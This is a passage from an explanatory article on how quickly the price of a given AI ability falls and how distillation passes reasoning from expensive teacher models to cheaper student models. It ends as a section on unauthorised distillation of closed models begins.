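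Subscriptions loosen the link between price and use further. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, and additional questions cost nothing until the plan's limit. The Chinese company Z.ai sells access to its open-weight GLM-5.2 both by subscription and by the token. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, its coding plans start at $12.60 a month, while its token prices are $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output. The example query costs about nine cents at those token prices, so the cheapest plan saves money only for subscribers who send more than about 139 such queries a month. Subscriptions also cover the best closed models. Anthropic includes Fable 5.2 in its paid plans, and several ChatGPT plans included GPT-6 Astra within usage caps, according to Yotta Labs (2026).

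Many people pay nothing. In August OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users unlimited text conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its smaller models. Google lets developers use some Gemini models for free, but it uses what they send to improve its products, which it does not do with paying customers' data. Someone who asks a few questions a day is therefore limited by which models the free tier includes. Token prices matter far more to developers and to anyone who wants to run a model thousands of times without supervision.

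## How fast the price of a given ability falls

To measure how fast capable AI gets cheaper, researchers pick a test score and find the lowest cost of reaching it at different dates. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, calls this measure "expenditure at fixed score". It has no finite value until some model reaches the score, and only then can the price of that ability start to fall.

Published estimates of the price decline range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. The studies define price differently, include different models and cover different periods.

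### Token prices at a fixed score

In 2025, Epoch AI compared token prices on six benchmarks, mainly between April 2023 and March 2025. For each benchmark it took a well-known model's score as a threshold. It then listed the later models that reached the threshold at a new lowest price, and fitted an exponential curve to those prices. One threshold was GPT-4's 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

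| Model | Release | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33% | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 50% | $15.00 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 36% | $6.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 33% | $0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 39% | $0.13 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 |

The fitted curve falls 40-fold a year, while using only the first and last prices gives about 27-fold. The price fell unevenly, dropping 99 percent in the six months to May 2024 and then hardly moving for seven months. The threshold is also low, since guessing among the four options on each question scores 25 percent.

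Across all the benchmarks and thresholds, the yearly fall in price ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a coding test fell slowest, measured over 18 months. The price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell fastest, from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months. The yearly figure for that fall is based on only four models and extends the seven-month pace to a full year. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls were also the most recent and might not persist.

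Newer reasoning models also write more tokens per answer, so the cost of an answer may have fallen less than the price per token.

### The cost of a whole test

Gundlach and colleagues dealt with this problem by pricing whole benchmark runs. They took the number of tokens each model used on a test from Epoch AI's records and multiplied it by the lowest token prices available at the time, which they recovered from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. The tests were GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. For each test they fitted this equation:

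log(cost of run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The logit of a score Y is ln(Y / (1 − Y)). It stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 90 to 95 percent counts for more than going from 50 to 55. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost between models with the same score. On GPQA Diamond it is about −1.67, which means the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5.3 (e^1.67) a year.

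The main results use only models that offered good value when they appeared, meaning that no earlier model was both cheaper and better:

| Test | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval | Price points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

The paper summarizes these results as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. The evidence is much weaker for software than for science and mathematics, because the interval for SWE-bench Verified extends below 1, meaning the price may not have fallen. When the researchers included every model, the yearly falls shrank to 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold. They suggest that many developers had goals other than scoring well cheaply on these tests, such as speed.

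Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the gap between their results and Epoch AI's to the extra tokens that reasoning models generate. Their data also start a year later, which leaves out a period when the market was new and prices may have moved unusually fast, and include almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Both studies found that prices fell faster at higher levels of performance. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. One likely reason is that reaching a score is expensive when only one or two models can do it, which leaves other developers a lot of room to offer a lower price. If so, the price of a new ability falls fastest at first, and any constant yearly rate is an approximation.

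### Algorithms, hardware and competition

A price can fall because the work takes less computation, because computation gets cheaper, or because sellers accept smaller profits. Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate these causes, because competition among hosts should keep those models' prices close to cost. Among the best-value open-weight models, the cost of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold a year on the mock AIME.

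Some of that fall came from hardware. The researchers used an earlier estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing performance drops 30 percent a year, a factor of 1 / 0.7, or 1.43. Dividing 4.6 and 4.7 by 1.43 leaves 3.2 and 3.3, so they attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms. "Algorithms" here covers everything except hardware and profit margins, including better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation.

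The threefold figure is rough, with 90 percent intervals of about 1.5 to 7 on one test and 1.4 to 8 on the other. It also depends on looking only at the best-value models. Across all the open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than expected from hardware improvements alone. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, an earlier paper by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, used different methods on open-weight token prices and found falls of 3-fold to 12-fold a year.

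The researchers attribute the faster fall in prices among closed models to shrinking profit margins. This part of the trend is limited, because competition can't keep lowering prices once they reach cost. Better algorithms could continue to reduce the cost itself.

A third study, Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), attributes −0.9 percent of the fall in costs to graphics chips and about 104 percent to a residual that Du interprets as better software and model design. Gundlach and colleagues' figures attribute roughly 15 to 20 percent of the fall to hardware, measured on a logarithmic scale. Du's result is hard to accept as it stands because a residual includes whatever the other terms fail to measure, including thinner profit margins, and Du argues elsewhere in the paper that competition sped up the price decline after May 2024. Both studies still find that hardware was a minor cause.

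Du's price trends also look much slower than the others. Du collected 62 launch and list prices from 2020 to 2026, sorted the models into tiers, and fitted an exponential curve to each tier. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, which means they fell only 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. Flagship prices had no clear trend, since the curve explained just 3 percent of their variation.

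These curves do not hold ability constant. If a developer replaces a model with a much better one at the same price, Du's method records no change. The tiers also depend on price, so a mid-priced model that becomes cheap enough counts as an economy model. In a separate estimate that adjusts for quality, Du finds that cost fell 99.3 percent from early 2023 to late 2025. That is about sixfold a year, within Gundlach and colleagues' range, although Du's quality scores are a rough composite of test results.

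Du also reports that reasoning models cost an average of 31.5 times as much per token as other models. That figure averages the ratios for four quarters (83, 19, 0.5 and 23), each based on a single reasoning model. The 0.5 is for DeepSeek-R1, which cost $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du concludes that the premium came from market power, since DeepSeek could not otherwise have sold reasoning so cheaply. R1's price does show that reasoning models can have low token prices. But o1 and R1 were different models, and comparing their token prices cannot show how much of the gap was profit. The comparison also leaves out the number of tokens used, which is the main expense of reasoning.

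### Why the best results keep getting more expensive

Although the cost of reaching a fixed score falls, the best score available has become more expensive to reach. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-setting model on their three tests rose 3 to 18 times each year. They show how both trends can hold with an example in which inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The rates are imprecise because each test had only five to seven record-setting models. Higher spending accompanied about half of the apparent progress on GPQA Diamond and a much smaller share on the other two tests.

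Ord expects high costs to persist because reasoning models improve largely by reasoning at greater length. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the non-reasoning model it probably came from. Reinforcement learning made the model somewhat better at the same output length, but most of the gain came from its new ability to make good use of reasoning traces about 30 times as long.

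More reinforcement learning also improves a model, but it is expensive. On OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more of this training raised accuracy on AIME from about 33 to 66 percent. On a logarithmic scale, accuracy rises half as fast with this training as with computation at inference, so going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more training instead of 100 times more inference. Developers could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the total training cost. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thinks xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025.

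Ord concludes that most further gains from this kind of training will have to come from longer deliberation, which costs money at every use.

Jean-Stanislas Denain answered this argument in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). He agrees that new abilities often cost a lot per use at first, but disputes that they stay expensive. Smaller models come to match larger ones, partly through distillation, and developers find ways to serve each token more cheaply. Newer models also reach the same result with fewer tokens. To score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

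Denain estimates that the price of a given ability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, but he says this trend might slow or be misleading. Below some size, a model probably can't do general work as an agent, however well its developer trains it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so a cheap model that matches an older one's score may not match it in ordinary use. Denain also finds Ord's evidence about training weak. It comes from a few points on company charts, and newer reinforcement learning methods may give better returns.

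Ord and Denain are mostly discussing different quantities, and Gundlach and colleagues' data support both of them. The best results have become more expensive, as Ord says, while last year's results have become cheaper, as Denain says. Ord also accepts Denain's point. In his December 2025 essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he expects that after a model first demonstrates an ability, people would have to wait for it to become affordable. The remaining disagreement is over how long and how expensive that wait will be.

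The essay measures the length of software tasks by the time a human expert needs. Ord took the longest tasks that a model could complete half the time and divided the spending by the human hours. OpenAI's o3 came to about $350 an hour at its limit of 1.5 hours, compared with $120 for a human engineer. On the tasks where each model gave the best value, the cost ranged from $0.40 to $40 an hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, and notes that METR may have overestimated the prices of OpenAI's models. The method also makes the typical task look more expensive than it was, because it divides the budget by 1.5 hours when that budget also covers the model's successes on much longer tasks.

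The falling cost of a fixed ability matters more for widening access than the rising cost of record performance. A task that a model could do last year is no harder now, so each fall in price lets more people do it. But anyone who needs the best model available, whether to do research or to defend against others who have it, may have to pay more over time. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to frontier models could become concentrated among users with large budgets.

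### From $1,000 to $1

If the cost of a task falls by the same factor every year, the time it takes to become affordable is:

years = log(starting cost / target cost) / log(yearly factor)

If a task costs $1,000 when a model can first do it, the cost has to fall by a factor of 1,000 to reach $1. That takes three years if the cost falls tenfold a year (log(1,000) / log(10) = 3), and about 4.3 years if it falls fivefold a year.

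| Yearly fall | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Years to reach $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (lowest GPQA Diamond scores) | $588 | $346 | 13.0 |
| 3-fold (algorithms alone) | $333 | $111 | 6.3 |
| 5-fold | $200 | $40 | 4.3 |
| 10-fold | $100 | $10 | 3.0 |
| 31-fold (highest GPQA Diamond scores) | $32 | $1 | 2.0 |

The 90 percent interval for the GPQA Diamond estimate alone, 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold, gives anything from 2.8 to 7.7 years. The calculation also assumes that a trend measured over 19 months continues for much longer. It covers only the cost of running the model, and if a person has to check the result, the cost of checking may not fall at all.

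New abilities may also start at a higher price each year. If a task that first becomes possible this year costs $1,000, and that starting price triples annually, a task that first becomes possible next year will start at $3,000. If its price then falls tenfold a year, it will take about 3.5 years to reach $1.

### New models and old prices

Most of the fall happens when a new model replaces an old one. In Epoch AI's price series for matching GPT-4's science score, every price belongs to a different model. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data where a closed model's price changed after release. Prices for some older models rose as cheap hosts stopped offering them. A business that keeps using the same model therefore gets little of the benefit, and one that switches has to check that the new model does the business's work properly.

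Several OpenAI models were exceptions in 2026. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent three weeks after launch and said it had made its serving systems more efficient. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. The table below compares these cuts with the price changes that came with new models. The earlier OpenAI prices come from a post on the company's developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*. Each cell gives the input and output price per million tokens.

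| Change in 2026 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, same model (July) | $1.00 / $6.00 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, same model (July) | $2.50 / $15.00 | $2.00 / $12.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same model, promotion (August) | $5.00 / $30.00 | $4.00 / $20.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna (September) | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol (September) | $4.00 / $20.00 | $2.00 / $10.00 |
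| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 (October) | $1.00 / $5.00 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra to GPT-6.1 Terra (October) | $2.00 / $12.00 | $1.00 / $5.00 |

Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that both GPT-6 models also scored higher on benchmarks than their predecessors. The price of a fixed ability therefore fell by more than the table shows.

The tenfold price cut for Haiku overstates the saving, however. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, the same text counts as about 30 percent more tokens than it did on Haiku 4.5, which reduces the cut to just under eightfold. The new model's higher rates for long prompts reduce it further. The amount of reasoning can also affect the cost of a request more than the token price does. Willison's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) reports that the same request for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle cost 0.09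 cents at low effort and 3.4 cents at maximum effort, a 36-fold difference.

An ability can become available in a cheaper model within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September at $10 for input and $50 for output. By late October it was selling GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 and $10. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes the new model as nearly matching Astra in programming, computer use and professional work. However, a small gap in average scores can include the hardest tasks, which are the ones people buy the top model for. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol at the same price as GPT-6.1 Sol, so customers got better performance instead of a lower bill.

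Prices for the top models rose over the same period. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million input tokens and its successor, GPT-5.5, cost $5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*. Sol continues that product line, and its price fell back to $2 with GPT-6 Sol, but by then OpenAI had added Astra above Sol. A customer who always bought the company's top standard model paid four times as much per input token for Astra in September as for GPT-5.4, and more than three times as much after OpenAI cut Astra's price to $8 in November.

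## How distillation passes reasoning from one model to another

Many cheap models get much of their reasoning ability from more expensive ones through distillation, which trains a "student" model using a "teacher" model's output. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it at Google to compress a large network, or the averaged predictions of several, into one small enough to serve many users. Developers now use three forms, which differ mainly in what they need from the teacher: its probabilities for every possible next token, text it has written, or its grades for text the student has written.

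### Matching the teacher's probabilities

An ordinary training example gives only the right answer, while a teacher model's probabilities also show which wrong answers are more plausible than others. In Hinton and colleagues' example, an image classifier might give a photo of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot. A student model that matches these probabilities learns something about how the teacher generalizes.

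A confident teacher gives wrong answers such small probabilities that they barely affect training, so Hinton and colleagues flatten the distribution. A network calculates a score z_i for each option and turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, T:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With scores of 8, 4 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 98.2, 1.8 and 0.03 percent. A temperature of 4 gives 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent. The order is the same, but the student can now learn from all three. Training adjusts the student to minimize this loss:

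loss = a × T² × Σ_i p_i × (−log q_i) + (1 − a) × (−log q_correct)

In the first term, p_i is the teacher's probability for an option and q_i is the student's, both at temperature T. The second term rewards the student for giving the correct answer a high probability at a temperature of 1. The weight a balances the two terms, and Hinton and colleagues got the best results when the first term had much more weight than the second. A higher temperature weakens the first term's effect on the student's parameters by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies that term by T² to compensate.

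Researchers tested distillation on images of handwritten digits. A large "teacher" network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller "student" network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The student made only 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's probabilities. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected its resulting bias against answering 3, the student still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the teacher's probabilities, which indicated how much other digits resembled a 3.

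For a language model, this method requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size DeepSeek uses, a text of 4.3 billion tokens requires about 550 trillion probabilities, or 1.1 petabytes at two bytes each. The student and teacher also normally need the same vocabulary, and in practice the developer needs the teacher's weights.

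### Training on the teacher's text

It is much simpler to have the teacher write out solutions and fine-tune the student on them, which means continuing its training so that it learns to predict that text. If x is the problem and y is the teacher's reasoning trace and answer, the loss is:

loss = −Σ_t log π_S(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here π_S is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, y_t, given the problem and the teacher's earlier tokens. A token the student assigned a probability of 90 percent adds 0.11 to the loss, and one it assigned 1 percent adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where the teacher wrote something the student was unlikely to write.

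*On-Policy Distillation*, a guide by Thinking Machines, which offers model training, points out that training a student on text sampled from the teacher pursues the same objective as matching the teacher's probabilities, given enough samples. Each sample shows only one of the teacher's possible choices, so the student needs more samples than it would if it saw the probabilities. But the developer needs only the text, and the two models can have different designs and vocabularies. DeepSeek could therefore use R1's traces to train Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models.

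The disadvantage is that the student model trains only on text the teacher wrote. When it later generates its own text, it may make a mistake the teacher never makes, and it will have seen no examples of how to recover.

### Grading the student's own attempts

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempts and the teacher grades every token. Thinking Machines compares this to a chess coach rating each of a beginner's own moves. Reinforcement learning gives feedback only on the final result, and training on the teacher's text rarely covers the situations that the student's own attempts lead to.

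*Muted Distillation* (2026) gives the grade for each token as:

A_t = log π_T(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_S(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here π_T is the teacher's probability for the token the student generated. If the student assigned a token a probability of 60 percent, the grade is −3.4 when the teacher's probability is 2 percent and +0.4 when it is 90 percent. These grades replace the advantages used in reinforcement learning, where every token in an attempt gets the same credit.

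Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan. The correct answer is zero, because they melt, but the student model treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher model gave the lowest scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalize the final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding tokens.

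The teacher only has to supply its probability for each token the student wrote. It can calculate these in one pass because the text is already written. Some developers compare the two models on more tokens at each position. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), for example, uses the student's 16 most likely tokens. In either case, the developer needs the teacher's weights or an interface that returns probabilities for text the teacher did not write.

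On-policy distillation also penalizes different errors. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) sets out the two standard measures of how far a student's probabilities are from the teacher's, called Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences:

forward KL = Σ π_T × log(π_T / π_S)

reverse KL = Σ π_S × log(π_S / π_T)

Training on the teacher's text minimizes the forward version, and on-policy distillation usually minimizes the reverse. Suppose a teacher solves a problem by method A or method B equally often and blunders 0.1 percent of the time. The table compares two imaginary students, with a lower divergence counting as better:

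| Student | Method A | Method B | Blunder | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one method | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.76 | 0.68 |
| Uses both but blunders often | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |

When a teacher uses two methods, forward KL favors a student that has learned both, even if it makes mistakes, while reverse KL favors one that reliably uses a single method. A small model that cannot copy everything the teacher does may be more useful if it does one thing well. However, on-policy distillation grades only what the student writes, so it cannot teach a step the student never tries. Developers therefore usually train the student on the teacher's text first.

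### From problems to a finished student

A developer starts by choosing problems that the student cannot already solve. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions, from old competition problems to a statistics department's doctoral exams, and had a Gemini model write a trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two existing models could solve, which left 24,496. From these they chose 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas, favoring those with longer traces. They also removed questions that overlapped with the tests they planned to use.

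The developer then discards bad traces. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek generated several attempts at each problem and kept only the correct ones. It used another model to check answers that a simple program could not check. It also threw out traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. If the teacher is right half the time, the developer has to generate an average of two traces for each correct one. The hardest problems may yield no correct traces, which skews the data toward problems that are easy for the teacher.

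The developer then fine-tunes the student, usually in a few passes through the data. Reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation can improve it further. Thinking Machines cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team for a model that scored 55.0 percent on the 2024 AIME after training on a teacher's text. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 hours of chip time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800 hours. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which only distillation requires.

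Thinking Machines got a similar result with a model of 8 billion parameters. Training on teacher-written solutions to 400,000 problems brought it to 60 percent on the same test, and the company estimated that reaching 70 percent this way would take about 2 million problems. On-policy distillation reached 70 percent with about 77,000 more problems. It used one-ninth of the computation that the first method would have needed if the teacher's solutions already existed, and one-thirtieth if they had to be generated.

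By 2026, developers were also using distillation to build their largest models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then trained a single student on the student's own attempts, with more than ten specialists as teachers. This replaced the stage in which earlier models were trained on a mixture of tasks with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek compared the student's and teachers' probabilities across the whole vocabulary, because grading only the tokens the student wrote made training unstable. It saved the output of each teacher's last layer and recalculated the probabilities as needed, to avoid storing them all.

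### DeepSeek-R1's students

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six distilled models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It trained them on 804,745 samples with an average length of 5,355 tokens. About 600,000 are reasoning examples written by an intermediate version of R1. The rest cover tasks such as writing and translation, and DeepSeek reused some of them from the training data for its earlier model V3. Its description of the data as 800,000 samples generated with R1 is therefore slightly misleading.

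The students had no reinforcement learning of their own. For comparison, DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671B) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled student, 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
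| Same 32B base, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distilled student, 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32B student did much better than the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, and even the 7B student beat that model in mathematics. But distillation still depended on reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek had already done on a model about 20 times the size of the 32B student. Reinforcement learning may also work poorly when it starts from a small model. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. Reinforcement learning later improved a 7B model specialized in mathematics, but only to 22.3 percent on AIME.

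### How few examples are enough

Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on their 1,000 selected traces. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the model's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent. When the model would have stopped reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to its trace so that it continued, which raised the score to 56.7 percent.

Only 53.6 percent of the traces led to a correct answer. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. The choice of questions mattered more than whether the answers were correct. A model trained on 1,000 randomly selected questions scored 36.7 percent on AIME. Training on all 59,000 took 56 times as much computation and produced a model that scored 53.3 percent. That model solved only one more of AIME's 30 problems than the model trained on the 1,000 questions the researchers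 had chosen.

The researchers suggest that the model had already seen much reasoning while learning to predict text, and that fine-tuning only activates its ability to reason. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion. This explanation fits the evidence that reinforcement learning also changes only a small share of a model's token choices. But 1,000 examples did not bring out everything the model could learn. A different 32B model trained on 17,000 traces scored 63.3 percent, and DeepSeek's student scored 72.6 percent after 800,000 examples. Some of that difference may come from the teachers, since the 1,000 traces came from Gemini and the larger sets came from R1.

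### What transfers poorly

Small student models learn methods more easily than facts. DeepSeek's 1.5B student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME math test but much lower on GPQA Diamond, whose science questions also require factual knowledge. A model learns most of its facts during pretraining, when it learns to predict text. DeepSeek-V4's pretraining used more than 32 trillion tokens, about 7,400 times as many as in the R1 students' distillation data.

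Size also limits how much a model can remember. DeepSeek compared the base versions of its smaller and larger V4 models, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. The smaller model came fairly close to the larger one on a set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 57.4 percent to 64.5, but fell well behind on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, scoring 30.1 percent to 55.2. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports tests of 14 models, including some of R1's students, in which longer deliberation did not make up for such gaps.

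A student model can also sound more knowledgeable than it is. Thinking Machines cites earlier research in which students copied a teacher's style and confidence without matching its accuracy. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that training on long traces mostly changed how likely students were to use stylistic words such as "wait" and "But".

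Long tasks are hard for agents because mistakes accumulate. A student with a 1 percent chance of an unrecoverable error at each step will finish about 82 percent of 20-step tasks but only 13 percent of 200-step tasks. R1's data also gave its students little practice at long tasks, since almost every example was a single question and answer. DeepSeek warned that this might limit R1 itself in longer conversations. On-policy distillation should help, because the student learns from situations that its own mistakes create. *Muted Distillation* applies it to agents one turn at a time, and DeepSeek built its V4 training system to handle sequences of a million tokens. It is still unclear how well the method works on very long tasks.

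There is less direct evidence about how students handle problems unlike those in their training set, because the usual tests resemble the training data. Muennighoff and colleagues included AIME problems from 1983 to 2021 in their pool, then tested the student on AIME 2024. DeepSeek also trained on older competition problems, and three-quarters of its examples were mathematics or code. High scores therefore show that a student can solve new problems of a familiar kind. A narrow training set can make a student less accurate on a broader test. When Hinton and colleagues showed their student only 7s and 8s, it misread 13.2 percent of the test digits even after they corrected its biases, compared with less than 1 percent after ordinary distillation on all ten digits.

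### Why a stronger teacher can be worse

Li and colleagues trained students of different sizes on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. In one comparison, a reasoning model wrote long traces and an ordinary model of the same size wrote short solutions. In another, the teachers were ordinary models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table shows the average scores of the Qwen students on five mathematics tests:

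| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Student models with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short solutions, while the 32B student gained almost 14 points from long ones. The size of the teacher mattered less, and a larger teacher clearly hurt only the smallest student. A strong teacher may use facts or make leaps in reasoning that a small student cannot reproduce, so the student learns to imitate the form of the argument without being able to carry out the steps.

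Small models seem to struggle with long traces partly because they lack knowledge. A 1.5B model specialized in mathematics had much less trouble with them than a general model of the same size. DeepSeek's smallest student may have done so well on R1's long traces because it also started from a mathematics model and had about 100 times as many examples. Mixing long and short traces helps too. Li and colleagues' 3B student scored 45.9 when a fifth of its examples were long and the rest short, better than with either kind alone.

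However, a teacher that reasons more briefly can produce a weaker student. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers of the same size and nearly the same accuracy, one of which had learned to reason more briefly. The student scored 58.96 percent with the ordinary teacher and 56.88 percent with the brief one. The paper attributes the difference to the brief teacher discouraging steps that the student still needed.

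A larger or higher-scoring teacher does not always produce a better student. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than one with 32 billion. R1 often failed to teach a 3B model well, but a 4B teacher could also be too weak for a 14B student. Teachers from unrelated model families often did poorly too. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for on-policy distillation to succeed: the models need compatible ways of reasoning, and the teacher must be able to do something the student has not already learned, which a higher test score alone does not guarantee.

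### What the training data costs

Falling inference prices make distillation cheaper because the developer pays for the text the teacher generates. A set of 800,000 traces of 8,000 tokens each, or 6.4 billion tokens, would cost about $22,000 at DeepSeek V4 Pro's original price of $3.48 per million output tokens, and $160,000 at $25 per million, an illustrative price for a more expensive teacher. If the developer threw away half the traces and still wanted to end up with 800,000, the cost would double in either case.

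DeepSeek's own costs suggest that these figures are realistic. The company estimated that creating R1's fine-tuning data took 5,000 hours of chip time, worth about $10,000. Buying that many tokens at R1's early list price of $2.19 per million would have cost about $9,400. Both amounts are small compared with DeepSeek's figure of $284,000 for training R1-Zero and R1, which excludes the cost of the base model.

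A small dataset of a thousand traces, each 8,000 tokens long, would cost $28 at the lower price and $200 at the higher one, though someone still has to choose the questions well. On-policy distillation can also save money, because the cheaper student model generates the text and the teacher only scores it.

Falling prices and distillation reinforce each other. If the price of a given ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a dataset that costs $160,000 today will cost $16,000 to $32,000 next year from an equally able teacher. More developers can then afford to train students. Those students are cheaper to run than their teacher, which further lowers the price of its abilities. Some can also teach other models. This works best for abilities that a teacher already has. DeepSeek expects that going beyond those abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning,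 which remain expensive.

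## Distillation of closed models without permission, and attempts to prevent it

Developers often distill their own models, and many open-weight licenses let anyone distill the models they cover. But the strongest models to distill from are usually closed, and their owners don't want competitors training on the output. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. During 2026, Anthropic and the US government accused Chinese developers of training on the output of American models anyway, on a very large scale.

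Distillation itself is not illegal. The limits on it come from contracts rather than copyright, according to TechInformed, so the accusations are about whether the companies had permission and how they got access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines "illicit distillation" as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorization, and adds that fraud typically makes it possible.

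### Anthropic's accusations

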